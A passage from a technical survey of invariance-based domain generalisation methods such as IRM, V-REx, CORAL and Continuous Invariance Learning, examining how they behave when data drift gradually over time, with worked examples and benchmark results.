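Even then, V alone is not optimal if the model can combine the rules. Suppose it follows S on a random fraction t of inputs and V on the others. The objective becomes 0.5 − 0.2t + 0.0025βt², and for β above 40 it is lowest at t = 40/β. At β = 80 the model still follows S half the time, and no finite β removes S completely. A penalty on the standard deviation would instead add 0.05βt, and V alone would be optimal once β exceeded 4. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argued in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx's penalty had no theoretical justification, and proposed a slightly different one with a scheme for tuning its weight.

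In ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of coloured digits, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 17.1% for ERM, 22.3% for GroupDRO, 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for V-REx. A model given only greyscale images reached 73.0%. These results show that the penalties can work, but Krueger and colleagues reused the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and acknowledge that some of the results depended on tuning with the test set.

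### Matching the features instead

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the features in different domains without looking at the labels. Sun and Saenko developed it in 2016 for adapting a network from one dataset to another. With several training domains, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e + λ · Σ_{e<e′} ‖C_e − C_e′‖²

Here C_e is the covariance matrix of the model's features in domain e, and the second sum runs over all pairs of domains. Some versions also match the features' averages.

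CORAL penalises differences between domains in the distribution of the features, not in their relation to the label. In the two-feature example, S equals 1 half the time in both domains, so its variance is the same and the penalty is zero. S also has the lower error, so CORAL wrongly selects it. CORAL can also penalise a feature it should keep, because the distribution of a causal feature can change between domains, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out.

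### Why each domain needs many examples

For each domain, IRM needs the slope of the risk, REx and GroupDRO need the risk itself, and CORAL needs a covariance matrix. Each of these is an average over one domain's distribution, so the learner has to estimate it from many examples from that domain. For IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared slope by multiplying the slopes from two separate random batches, which must both come from the same domain.

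The number of examples per domain matters because the differences to detect may be small. In domains A and B, the error of S is only 5 percentage points from its mean. An error rate of 25% measured on 75 examples has a standard error of 5 points, so in domains of that size the noise is as large as the difference to be detected.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on the number of examples that IRM needs. The bound grows as 1/ε², where ε is the size of the violation tolerated in the IRM constraint, and the resulting predictor is within a distance of order √ε from the ideal one. Halving that distance therefore multiplies the bound by 16. The analysis covers linear and polynomial models and assumes that there are enough domains.

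### How many domains are enough

Invariance across the training domains is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM minimises the worst-case risk over all possible domains under certain conditions. The most demanding condition is that every representation invariant across the training domains is also invariant across all domains. They add that nobody has yet found general conditions on the training domains that guarantee this in their setting, although such conditions are known for simpler models.

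For linear models, the conditions set a minimum number of domains. Each domain adds an equation that an invariant predictor must satisfy, and a predictor that relies on spurious features can satisfy a few of them by coincidence. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, study a variant of REx that reweights the examples before comparing risks. They prove that a linear model with equal weighted risks across domains cannot use the spurious features if there are more domains than spurious dimensions and the domains are not degenerate. The IRM calculation above follows the same pattern, with two domains and one spurious feature.

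Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for IRM that counts all d dimensions of the input, whether or not they are spurious. If the representation has rank r, which is roughly the number of independent features it keeps, the theorem requires more than

d − r + d/r

training domains that differ in a sufficiently varied way. With 100 inputs, this is more than 199 domains for a representation of rank 1 and more than 52 for one of rank 50. With two inputs and rank 1 it is more than three, although two were enough in the example. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two domains were often enough in their experiments. They were unable to prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

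The theorem for REx also needs a number of domains proportional to the number of inputs. It considers domains in which one input is set to a fixed value, and it requires three such values for each input, or 300 domains for 100 inputs. It requires three because a non-causal model has the same risk in different domains only if the input's values solve a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so the model cannot have the same risk at all three values.

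These theorems guarantee little when there are few domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examined how IRM can fail. According to Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023), that paper showed that a predictor can come close to the optimum of IRMv1 and match IRM on the training domains, yet do no better than ERM on very different domains.

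A drifting stream makes it hard to meet both requirements. It passes through very many distributions, which would supply plenty of equations, but it may provide only one example from each, too few to estimate any of them.

### What a list of domains leaves out

The available datasets also make it natural to treat domains as a finite list. PACS is sorted by image style, and medical datasets often record the hospital. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines domain generalisation over a list of K source domains. The only requirement is that these domains differ from one another and from the target domain. They can be in any order and any distance apart.

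None of the objectives above uses the order of the domains either. Suppose there are five domains, recorded in order, with p = 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The errors of S are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their sum is 1.5, their largest value is 0.5 and their variance is 0.02, whatever the order of the domains. A person who saw the errors in order would guess that the next one is 0.6. The minimax version of REx extrapolates, but in every direction at once. From domains A and B, the weights that reach p = 0.75 also reach p = 0.95 when swapped, and the method does not indicate which of the two lies in the future.

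Arjovsky and colleagues allow domains to be defined by time, among other things, so a researcher can divide a stream into periods and apply these methods. But the methods then treat the periods as unordered categories and don't use the fact that March lies between February and April.

Dividing the data more finely does not always help. Duan and colleagues describe an online retailer that predicted which customers would stop buying. The training data came from customers who joined between January and September 2012, before the retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion in October. For customers who joined a year or more later, the neural network's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a customer who leaves above one who stays, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. Large email discounts were associated with more departures before the promotion and fewer afterwards. Dividing the training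 data by month would have produced nine domains, but none would have contained the promotion, so comparing them might not have revealed that the discount feature was unreliable.

### Infinitely many domains, drawn at random

Some theories allow for infinitely many domains. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) treat each domain as a random draw from a population of domains, much as ordinary learning theory treats each example. The training set still contains finitely many domains, but they are sampled from that population, so the learner may do well on a new domain from it. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to perform reasonably well across a whole family of domains.

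These theories remove the limit on the number of domains, but the order still carries no information. If the domains are independent draws from one population, every ordering is equally probable, and the tenth domain is no more like the ninth than like the first. Under gradual drift, neighbouring distributions are similar, and the next one may lie outside the range of all the earlier ones, so a new draw from the old population would be a poor model of it.

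### Does ordinary training do just as well?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared invariance methods with carefully tuned ERM in DomainBed, a suite that tests every method on the same datasets with the same rules for choosing settings. No method reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on four of the datasets and got similar results:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
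| ColoredMNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

DomainBed holds out each domain in turn and averages the results, so its ColoredMNIST figures are not directly comparable with the 68.7% above. Still, V-REx and IRM have no visible advantage over ERM in those figures, although ColoredMNIST was designed to show one.

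Part of the reason is probably how the settings were chosen. Krueger and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, as is usual with DomainBed. In the two-feature example, S predicts the label correctly for 85% of such examples and V for 75%, so this procedure would select a penalty too weak to remove S. Choosing a strong enough penalty requires an outside reason to distrust S, or data from a domain where it fails.

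Whether an invariance penalty helps also depends on the dataset. If one classifier is best in every domain, as Zhu and colleagues suspect of the usual image benchmarks, ERM can find it without the penalty. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues prove that IRM and ERM converge on the same predictor under covariate shift and need similar amounts of data, because the whole input is already an invariant representation. In their tests on four versions of ColoredMNIST, IRM and ERM performed about equally on the version with covariate shift, and IRM did much better on the three in which the relation between colour and label changed.

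Some invariance methods also have trouble when both kinds of change occur together. Suppose an invariant predictor has an error of 10% on clear images and 40% on blurred ones. If 20% of the images are blurred in one domain and 60% in another, its errors are 16% and 28%, with a variance of 0.0036. V-REx would penalise this predictor more heavily than S in the earlier example. Wong and colleagues show that REx can fail in such cases even with unlimited data. IRM finds the right predictor given enough data, but performs poorly with limited data.

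Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer another explanation, which is that the training domains have to differ enough. They trained models on two versions of ColoredMNIST and tested them on a domain where colour matches the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of training images | Colour matches the label in 90% and 50% of training images |
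|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Greyscale model | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Every method that saw colour improved when the domains were further apart, and IRM overtook ERM. But the experiment also made colour less predictive overall. Across both training domains, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the first version and 70% in the second, while the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time in both. Shape is the better predictor in the second version, so ERM has a reason to use it regardless of how the domains differ. In the two-feature example, pooling equal amounts of data from p = 0.9 and p = 0.5 gives exactly the same distribution as p = 0.7 throughout, so ERM would learn the same rule from either.

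For a given average, a difference between domains can therefore help IRM in a way that it cannot help ERM. IRM's larger improvement fits Zheng and Teng's explanation, although the weaker colour signal would also have helped IRM. Their theorems add little support because they are stated for any estimator, including one that ignores the data, and so cannot be correct as stated. Zheng and Teng tested only synthetic data and acknowledge that the degree of shift in real data is usually unknown.

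### When no feature is fully invariant

Invariance methods assume that the invariant features are enough for good predictions. If they are not, the constraint can remove most of the information a model could use. Suppose the two-feature example had no V. The best scale for S differs between domains A and B, so the only predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the input and is right half the time. If p then stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, a predictor that followed S would be right at least 80% of the time.

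Choraria and colleagues study a case between these extremes. The outcome is

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise

where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent and have the same variance σ². The coefficient c is 1 in some domains and −1 in others. A third input, x₃, is a noisy copy of y and is spurious. Across all domains, the only invariant predictor uses x₁ alone, and its average squared error is 2σ². A model that knew c could use x₂ as well and halve the error to σ².

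Their remedy, partial invariance, groups training domains that have the same c and applies IRM within each group. Within a group, x₂ has a stable relation to y, so the model can keep x₂ while still discarding x₃. Predicting in a new domain requires knowing which group it belongs to. The method therefore gives up the worst-case guarantee in return for better predictions when the group is known.

Finding the groups without outside information takes a lot of computation, because there are 511 ways to divide 10 domains into two groups and 524,287 ways to divide 20. Each group also has fewer domains than the whole set, which makes it harder to reach the number of domains that the identification theorems require. Zheng and Teng included partial invariance in their ColoredMNIST tests, where it reached 18.4% and 58.5%, against 15.2% and 57.4% for IRM, but those gains are within the variation between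 runs.

Choraria and colleagues also expect ERM to beat both methods when the inputs contain only causes of the outcome, because there is nothing spurious to remove. When there are spurious inputs, they suggest forming the groups from metadata, such as the community a text comes from. A date could also define the groups if the relation changed at a known time, but a steady drift has no natural point at which to divide the data.

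## Can invariance methods work when the data drift gradually?

Invariance methods need many examples from each domain, but a gradually drifting stream may provide only one from each distribution. The usual remedy is to split the stream into windows of consecutive examples and treat the examples in each window as if they came from one distribution. This requires choosing a window length, which can be too long or too short.

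### Choosing the length of the windows

In the two-feature example, V matches the label 75% of the time throughout. Suppose that p, the probability that S matches the label, falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.7 over 8,000 examples. The error from following S then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, averaging 0.2, while the error from following V stays at 0.25. Ordinary training leads a model to rely on S because its average error is lower. V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks across domains, should lead it to rely on V because V's error never changes.

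The variance of the errors measured in the windows comes partly from the drift and partly from chance. Values spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, and averaging within windows can only lower this. Chance adds e(1 − e)/m to the variance when a window holds m examples and the true error is e. Averaged over the drift, e(1 − e) is 0.157 for S, and for V it is 0.1875. The expected variances are therefore

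S: at most 0.0033 + 0.157/m

V: 0.1875/m

When m is below about nine, the variance is larger for V than for S, even though V does not drift. The table shows the effect on V-REx. Its last column gives the smallest penalty weight at which V beats S, using the average error instead of the sum so that the number of windows does not affect the balance between error and penalty.

| Examples per window | Variance for S | Variance for V | Penalty weight needed |
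|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.0025 | below 0.0001 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0019 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.0112 | 0.0094 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.0190 | 0.0188 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.0425 | 0.0469 | none is enough |
| 1 | 0.1600 | 0.1875 | none is enough |

With one example per window, each measured error is either 0 or 1, and the variance depends only on the overall error rate. Shuffling the examples would not change the variance, so the penalty contains no information about the drift. It favours the feature with fewer errors, as ordinary training already does.

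Long windows work well here because the drift always goes in the same direction. If p instead fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in the first half of the stream and climbed back in the second, S would have an average error of 0.2 in each half. With two windows, the drift would then contribute nothing to the variance, and S would appear invariant. With four windows, the errors would be 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and the variance would again be 0.0025.

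If this cycle repeated every 40 examples, a quarter of a cycle would contain only ten examples, and noise would again make V look less stable than S (0.0188 against 0.0182). A learner that knew the cycle's length could avoid this by pooling examples from the same phase, such as those recorded at 9 a.m. on different days. Otherwise, it has to guess a window length that is short compared with the drift but still contains enough examples.

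The data still contain the information despite the noise. For the steady fall, a straight line fitted to the 8,000 individual errors of S against time would have a slope about 13 times its standard error. The line fit uses the order of the examples, which the variance penalty ignores.

### A theorem about domains that are too small

In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analyse the same problem for a learner that uses REx to choose between an invariant feature and a spurious one. They assume that the true risk of the spurious feature is normally distributed across domains with variance σ_R², while the risk of the invariant feature is the same in every domain. Each example's loss also deviates from its domain's average by normal noise, with standard deviation σ_V for the invariant feature and σ_S for the spurious one. As the number of examples per domain grows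 without limit, the probability that REx selects the invariant feature approaches 1. If there are about as many domains as examples, REx selects the spurious feature with probability at least 1/4.

The reasoning is the same as in the two-feature example. With m examples per domain, noise adds σ²/m to the variance of the measured risks, so the invariant feature gets the larger penalty when

σ_V² − σ_S² > m · σ_R²

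With the numbers above, this is 0.1875 − 0.157 > 0.0033m, which gives the limit of about nine examples.

The figure of 1/4 depends on Lin and colleagues' assumption that σ_V and σ_S are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, which makes each feature equally likely to be the noisier one. The probability that σ_V exceeds σ_S by more than z is ½e^(−λz), where λ is the rate of the distribution. This probability is 1/2 at z = 0 and falls to 1/4 at z = (ln 2)/λ. The theorem sets the number of domains so that the gap needed for failure equals this second value of z. With more domains, the same argument would give a probability closer to 1/2.

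When error rates (e) are below 50%, the more accurate feature always has less noise, because its e(1 − e) is smaller. Ordinary training relies on a spurious feature because it is more accurate, so that feature also has less noise and always has the advantage when domains are very small.

The theorem sets the threshold at a number of domains proportional to √n, where n is the total number of examples. Lin and colleagues conclude that REx can fail even when each domain has about √n examples, or 1,000 each in a dataset of a million. Their proof sketch does not support this, because the inequality above requires m to be below a fixed number, however large n is. The discrepancy arises because the full proof uses σ/√n for the noise, while the sketch correctly uses σ²/n. The conclusion for one example per domain still holds after this correction, but the probability of failure then depends on how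 σ_R compares with the noise.

### Splitting ColoredMNIST into 1,024 domains

Lin and colleagues also tested the effect on ColoredMNIST. They kept the same 50,000 training images but split the two original domains into 4, 8, 16 and eventually 1,024. The test accuracy of IRMv1 and REx fell as the number of domains rose. With 1,024 domains, IRMv1 reached 50.4% and REx 51.7%, about the same as guessing. The best of the nine existing methods, the game version of IRM, reached 58.3%, and Lin and colleagues' new method reached 67.2%.

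The correlation between colour and label in this test changes abruptly rather than gradually. Colour matches the label in 90% of images in the first 512 domains and 80% in the rest. The test shows what happens when a method receives far more domain labels than there are distributions. Merging each half of the domains into one would restore the original benchmark, but Lin and colleagues point out that a user normally does not know where the spurious correlation changes.

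Sampling noise in the penalty may explain only part of the fall. Each of the 1,024 domains has about 49 images. In the calculation above for error rates, the break-even point for these two correlations is 25 images per domain, so a variance penalty should still favour shape over colour, although it would need about twice the weight it needs with two domains. Lin and colleagues cite other work that found invariance methods are sensitive to overfitting in large neural networks. A network that can fit the noise in each small domain might well fail with more images per domain than a choice between two fixed rules would.

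### Predicting the time instead of the label

Lin and colleagues propose Continuous Invariance Learning (CIL), which avoids estimating anything for a single moment. If the features Φ(x) have a fixed relation to the label y, then y is independent of the time t given those features. IRM and REx test this by checking whether the label depends on the time, which requires many examples at each time. CIL instead checks whether the time depends on the label, so it needs many examples of each label, which a long stream usually has.

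The training procedure works as follows:

1. As in IRM, the model has a representation Φ and a classifier w.
2. A regression model h predicts the time from the features alone.
3. A second regression model, g, predicts the time from the features and the correct label.
4. If g has a lower squared error than h, the label carries extra information about the time, so its relation to the features must have changed.
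5. Training penalises the difference between the two errors, which pushes Φ to drop the features responsible.

The full objective is

min over Φ, w, h, max over g: loss(w(Φ(x)), y) + λ · [(h(Φ(x)) − t)² − (g(Φ(x), y) − t)²]

averaged over all examples. Training alternates between one step that improves g and one step that improves the other three.

In the two-feature example with the steady fall, let t run from 0 to 1. If the model uses S, the best h can do is predict 0.5, because S equals 1 half the time at every moment. But mismatches between S and the label become more common as p falls, so the average time is 0.479 for examples where they match and 0.583 for examples where they don't. The second regression model, g, can use this difference to lower its squared error by 0.0017, about 2% of the total. This gain is small but easy to detect, because noise would produce a gain of only about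 0.01% for each extra parameter that g fits to 8,000 examples. If the model uses V, the average time is 0.5 in every case and the penalty is zero.

Covariate shift alone does not trigger the penalty. If blurred images become more common over the years, h can use the blur to predict the time, but g has no advantage over h as long as the rule for labelling blurred images stays the same. This is an improvement on V-REx, which penalises an invariant predictor when hard inputs become more common, and on CORAL, which penalises any change in the features' covariance. The trained classifier also does not need the date of a new example, so it can be used on future dates even though they lie outside the training range.

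### Where the method has a blind spot

Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the average time, given the features, is the same for every label:

E[t | Φ(x)] = E[t | Φ(x), y]

Requiring equal average times is weaker than requiring independence from time. Suppose again that p falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then climbs back. Mismatches between S and the label are concentrated around the middle of the stream, while matches are slightly more common near both ends. Both groups have an average time of 0.5, so the penalty is zero and the method wrongly treats S as invariant. Splitting the stream into two equal windows also fails on this data, because S matches the label equally often in both halves.

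IRM and REx do not have this problem with a binary label if they have enough data per domain, because the average of a binary label determines its whole distribution, while the average of a continuous time does not. One fix would be to have the regression models also predict other functions of time. For instance, the average distance from the midpoint is 0.21 for mismatches and 0.26 for matches, so a model predicting that distance would detect the change. Each added function would catch some more patterns, but a user would have to choose the functions in advance.

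Label shift can make the condition impossible to satisfy. As in the clinic example, a change in the label frequencies also changes P(Y | X). Even a model that ignores the input violates the condition, because the label alone then gives information about the time. Only features that completely determine the label would satisfy it. The condition that IRM aims for has the same weakness.

### How Continuous Invariance Learning performed

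In one synthetic test, an invariant feature agrees with the label with probability 0.9, and a spurious feature's agreement changes over time, either along a straight line or along a sine curve. There are 2,000 training examples. Lin and colleagues ran IRMv1 and REx with different numbers of equal windows, which gives a direct picture of the trade-off:

| Windows | Examples per window | IRMv1, linear | REx, linear | IRMv1, sine | REx, sine |
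|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 66.2% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 500 | 55.4% | 55.8% | 69.9% | 64.1% |
| 8 | 250 | 47.9% | 46.5% | 59.0% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 125 | 30.7% | 44.1% | 56.9% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 40 | 27.3% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 25.9% | 41.9% | 41.3% | 63.3% |

Ordinary training reached 25.3% on the linear version and 36.2% on the sine version. With 100 windows, IRMv1 was hardly better than ordinary training, while REx kept much of its advantage. The best number of windows differs between the methods and, for REx, between the two kinds of drift. A user without data from the test period would have no direct way to find the best number.

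CIL needs no windows and reached 61.0% on the linear version and 76.3% on the other. The paper's main comparison overstates CIL's lead on the linear version because it lists REx at 46.5%, its result with eight windows, when REx reached 55.8% with four. The 61.0% and 55.8% are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 6.6 points for CIL and 12.5 for REx, so the 5-point lead is not firm evidence that CIL is better.

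Lin and colleagues also made a version of ColoredMNIST with 1,000 time steps in which the colour correlation actually drifts. CIL reached 57.2% accuracy on the linear version and 59.5% on the sine version, against 13.5% and 16.1% for ordinary training. These are the best results in the comparison, but a model that followed the digit's shape would reach about 75%, so CIL removed only part of the reliance on colour. IRMv1 stayed near 50% in both training and testing, whether it had 2 windows or 1,000. It apparently learned nothing useful in this experiment, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of window length.

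On three real tasks, the index was a year, an age or a time of day:

| Task | Index | Training range | Test range | ERM | Best earlier method | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a house's price above that year's average? | Year built | 1900–1950 | 1950–2000 | 73.9% | 75.4% (IRMv1) | 79.3% |
| Is an insurance claim fraudulent? | Customer's age | 19–49 | 50–64 | 72.8% | 74.4% (REx) | 75.0% |
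| Is a server's processor use above 13%? | Minute of the day | All other hours | 10:00–15:00 | 57.4% | 66.5% (IRMv1) | 71.3% |

The gains on house prices and server load far exceed the variation between runs, but the gain on insurance fraud does not. IRMv1 did best with 50 windows on house prices, and REx did best with two on insurance fraud, so the best window length also varies in real data.

### Wild-Time

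A broader test comes from Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of data that changed naturally over the years. It has five datasets and six tasks:

- Yearbook contains portraits of American high-school students from 1930 to 2013, and the task is to predict the gender recorded for each student.
- FMoW-Time contains satellite images from 2002 to 2017, which the model sorts into 62 types of land use.
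- MIMIC-IV contains hospital records from 2008 to 2019. One task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and the other is to predict readmission within 15 days.
- HuffPost contains news headlines from 2012 to 2018, which the model assigns to 11 topics.
- The arXiv dataset contains titles of research preprints from 2007 to 2022, which the model assigns to 172 subject categories.

Yao and colleagues wanted datasets that change gradually, so they left out one on drug binding, where accuracy fell suddenly in 2017. In their main test, a model trains on data from earlier years and makes predictions on data from later years.

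To apply CORAL, GroupDRO and IRM, Yao and colleagues slide a window along the sequence and treat each position as a domain. A five-year window over ten years of data gives six overlapping domains. The overlap makes neighbouring domains more alike, which weakens the signal these methods use. In the two-feature example with the steady fall, the error variance for S is 0.0008 when a window half as long as the stream slides from start to end, compared with 0.0025 for two separate halves. Overlapping windows still did better on average on five of the six tasks. On FMoW-Time, separate windows did better, raising IRM's accuracy from 45.0% to 49.7%. Shortening the windows lowered accuracy on Yearbook but raised it on FMoW-Time.

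The table shows average performance in the later years and, for comparison, how ordinary training performs on held-out data from the training years. The figures are accuracies, except for mortality, where they are AUROCs.

| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | CORAL | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0% | 79.5% | 77.5% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1% | 54.1% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 45.0% |
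| Readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Mortality | 90.9% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| HuffPost | 79.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| arXiv | 53.8% | 45.9% | 42.3% | 39.1% | 35.8% |

Yao and colleagues report that performance drops by an average of 20% between the training years and the later years. For ordinary training, the table shows a smaller average drop of 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the original performance. A typical user may see an even smaller drop, because Yao and colleagues tried several dates for dividing each dataset and kept the one with the largest drop.

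Accuracy can also drop because the later data are harder to predict, even with the right training data. Yao and colleagues checked this by training on a mixture of all years and testing on the later ones. On mortality, performance rose from 72.9% to 91.0%, so the model had lacked examples from the later years. On readmission, accuracy was lower with the mixture (57.2%) than with the early years alone (61.3%). The later readmissions therefore seem harder for any model of this kind to predict, and no invariance method could correct that.

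The three invariance methods clearly beat ordinary training only on mortality, by 3 to 5 points. Even that gain may be due to chance, because the mortality results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points for ordinary training. On FMoW-Time and arXiv, the methods scored up to 10 points below ordinary training, a gap far larger than the variation between runs.

IRM appears to have fitted the data less well in general, with no gain in stability to offset those losses. In a repeat with less training data, it was 6.5 points behind ordinary training on FMoW-Time both in the training years and afterwards. On arXiv it was 7 points behind in the training years and 10 points behind later. Yao and colleagues also gave IRM's penalty a weight of 1 on every dataset, so it is hard to know how much of the result reflects the idea of invariance rather than these settings.

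Yao and colleagues did not separate covariate shift from concept shift, so we cannot tell from their benchmark whether invariance methods fail on one or both. Label frequencies changed over time in every task, which makes exact invariance impossible for any features that do not fully determine the label.

### Later results on the yearbook portraits

Lin and colleagues reported that CIL reached 71.2% accuracy on Yearbook in the worst test period. On the same measure, Yao and colleagues reported 63.1% for ordinary training and 64.4% for IRM. But fine-tuning, which trains on the years in order so that the most recent data come last, reached 69.6%. On Yearbook, then, most of the improvement over ordinary training did not require an invariance penalty. On FMoW-Time, however, fine-tuning was on average 10 points worse than ordinary training.

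In *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of portraits but divided them differently, into 34 periods. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on a period between the training and test years, which is a better guide to future performance than held-out data from the training years. Average accuracy on the test periods was 87.8% for ordinary training and 85.4% for IRM. Another invariance method, which also limits how much information the features keep about the input, reached 89.7%. Their method, SYNC, reached 90.8%, and its accuracy in the worst period was 81.0%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training.

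SYNC assumes that the effect of a label's causes can change over time. It divides the features into fixed and evolving ones, and tries to remove spurious features from both groups. He et al. illustrate spurious features with a traffic camera whose pictures mostly show vehicles by day and empty roads by night, so a model can learn to use the light to predict whether vehicles are present. Another component of SYNC represents drift in the relation between causes and label, as when a patient builds up resistance to a drug.

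Strict invariance would discard such a cause, but a soft penalty might keep it. If V's accuracy in the two-feature example also drifted, from 0.75 to 0.65, the drift would add a variance of 0.0008 for V and 0.0033 for S, so the penalty could still distinguish them. Yao and colleagues make the related point that a relation may be invariant only within a certain period, so a model would have to detect when to replace it.

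SYNC's results give some support to modelling the drift, but mostly on artificial data. SYNC averaged 73.1% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training and 62.1% for IRM. Its average gain over ordinary training was 18 points on two synthetic datasets and a set of rotated digits, but 2.3 points on the other four datasets, which include the portraits. On one of those four, SYNC was slightly worse than ordinary training.

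### Learning the domains from the data

If the boundaries between domains in the sequence are unknown, a learner might try to infer the domains. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel) first trains an ordinary model. It then searches for the division of the examples that makes this model's features look least invariant, and applies an invariance method to the resulting groups. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) describes EIIL as effective even when domain labels are available.

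In the two-feature example, the ordinary model relies on S, so EIIL would put the examples where S predicts the label correctly in one group and the rest in the other. The relation between S and the label then differs as much as possible between the groups, so the invariance method discards S, which is the right outcome only because S is spurious.

No method can tell from unordered examples alone which feature is spurious. Suppose that in one dataset, S matches the label 90% of the time in one half of the data and 80% in the other, while V matches it 75% of the time in both. In a second dataset, S matches the label 85% of the time throughout, while V matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. When the halves of each dataset are pooled, the two datasets have the same distribution, but the invariant feature is V in the first and S in the second. Lin and colleagues cite a general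 proof of this impossibility from an earlier paper, *ZIN* (2022), by Lin, Zhu and Cui.

Timestamps remove the ambiguity because they show which feature's accuracy changes over time. The method in *ZIN* uses such extra information to learn the domains and the invariant features together. In a drifting stream, the method could split the data where the spurious relation differs most, so the user would not have to fix a window length in advance. Each domain would still need enough data to limit the noise.

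### Domains that arrive one after another

The methods described so far also assume that the learner can keep all the data and compare any two periods. Alesiani and colleagues consider a learner that receives one domain at a time and cannot go back to earlier ones, such as a model that trains on the records of one hospital after another.

IRM is poorly suited to this, because a learner cannot tell from a single domain which features are spurious. In the two-feature example, almost all predictors that satisfy the IRMv1 condition in one domain use S, so the learner needs some memory of earlier domains. It could store old examples, but Alesiani and colleagues note that it is often hard to know in advance how many would be enough.

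Their method stores a probability distribution over the model's parameters instead. After each domain, the learner looks for a new distribution q_t that gives a low loss on the new data and stays close to the previous one:

q_t = the q that minimises E[loss on domain t] + KL(q ‖ q_{t−1})

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It becomes infinite if q gives any weight to parameters that had zero weight under q_{t−1}. In principle, each step can therefore only narrow the set of acceptable models, until it contains just those that were acceptable in every domain. This argument is weaker in practice, because common choices such as the normal distribution give some weight to every parameter value. The method also requires, as in IRM, that no other classifier would do better in the current domain.

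Alesiani and colleagues compared eleven methods on ColoredMNIST with domains presented in sequence, including ordinary training, IRM and several methods designed to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks. The best possible accuracy was 75%. The best average accuracy was 46.0% after two domains, 47.1% after six and 31.0% after ten. All three are below the 50% that guessing would give, so even the best method still relied partly on colour. The best result was worse after ten domains than after two, even though seeing more domains should have made the spurious feature easier to identify.

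Each domain in these tests had tens of thousands of images. A learner on a drifting stream would receive only one example from each distribution, so it would have to cope with noisy windows as well as limited memory.

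## How accurately can a learner track a concept that keeps changing?

A learner that sees the correct label soon after each prediction can keep retraining on recent examples, so it does not need a feature that stays reliable forever. A spam filter can do this when users report the messages it missed. How well this works depends mainly on how fast the concept changes and how many examples the learner needs to learn it.

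### The drift rate and the VC dimension

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study a simple version of the problem. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. At step t, a function h_t gives the correct label of every input, without noise, and the learner predicts the next label from all the examples so far. The function can change a little at each step, and the drift rate Δ limits the change:

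P(h_t(X) ≠ h_{t+1}(X)) ≤ Δ

If Δ is 0.00001, the correct label changes for at most one input in 100,000 from one step to the next. This is pure concept shift, because P(X) stays the same.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures how flexible the set of classifiers available to the learner is. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds that label everything above them positive have d = 1, because they can give one input either label but can't label the lower of two inputs positive and the higher one negative. Linear classifiers with n features have d = n + 1. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d.

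### Estimation error plus staleness

Suppose the learner trains on the last m examples and ignores the rest. Its error then has two sources.

One source of error is estimation error, which comes from having only m examples. Without label noise, a single mistake is enough to rule out a classifier. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs makes no mistakes on m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is small once m is well above 1/ε. For a set of classifiers with VC dimension d, the estimation error is about d/m.

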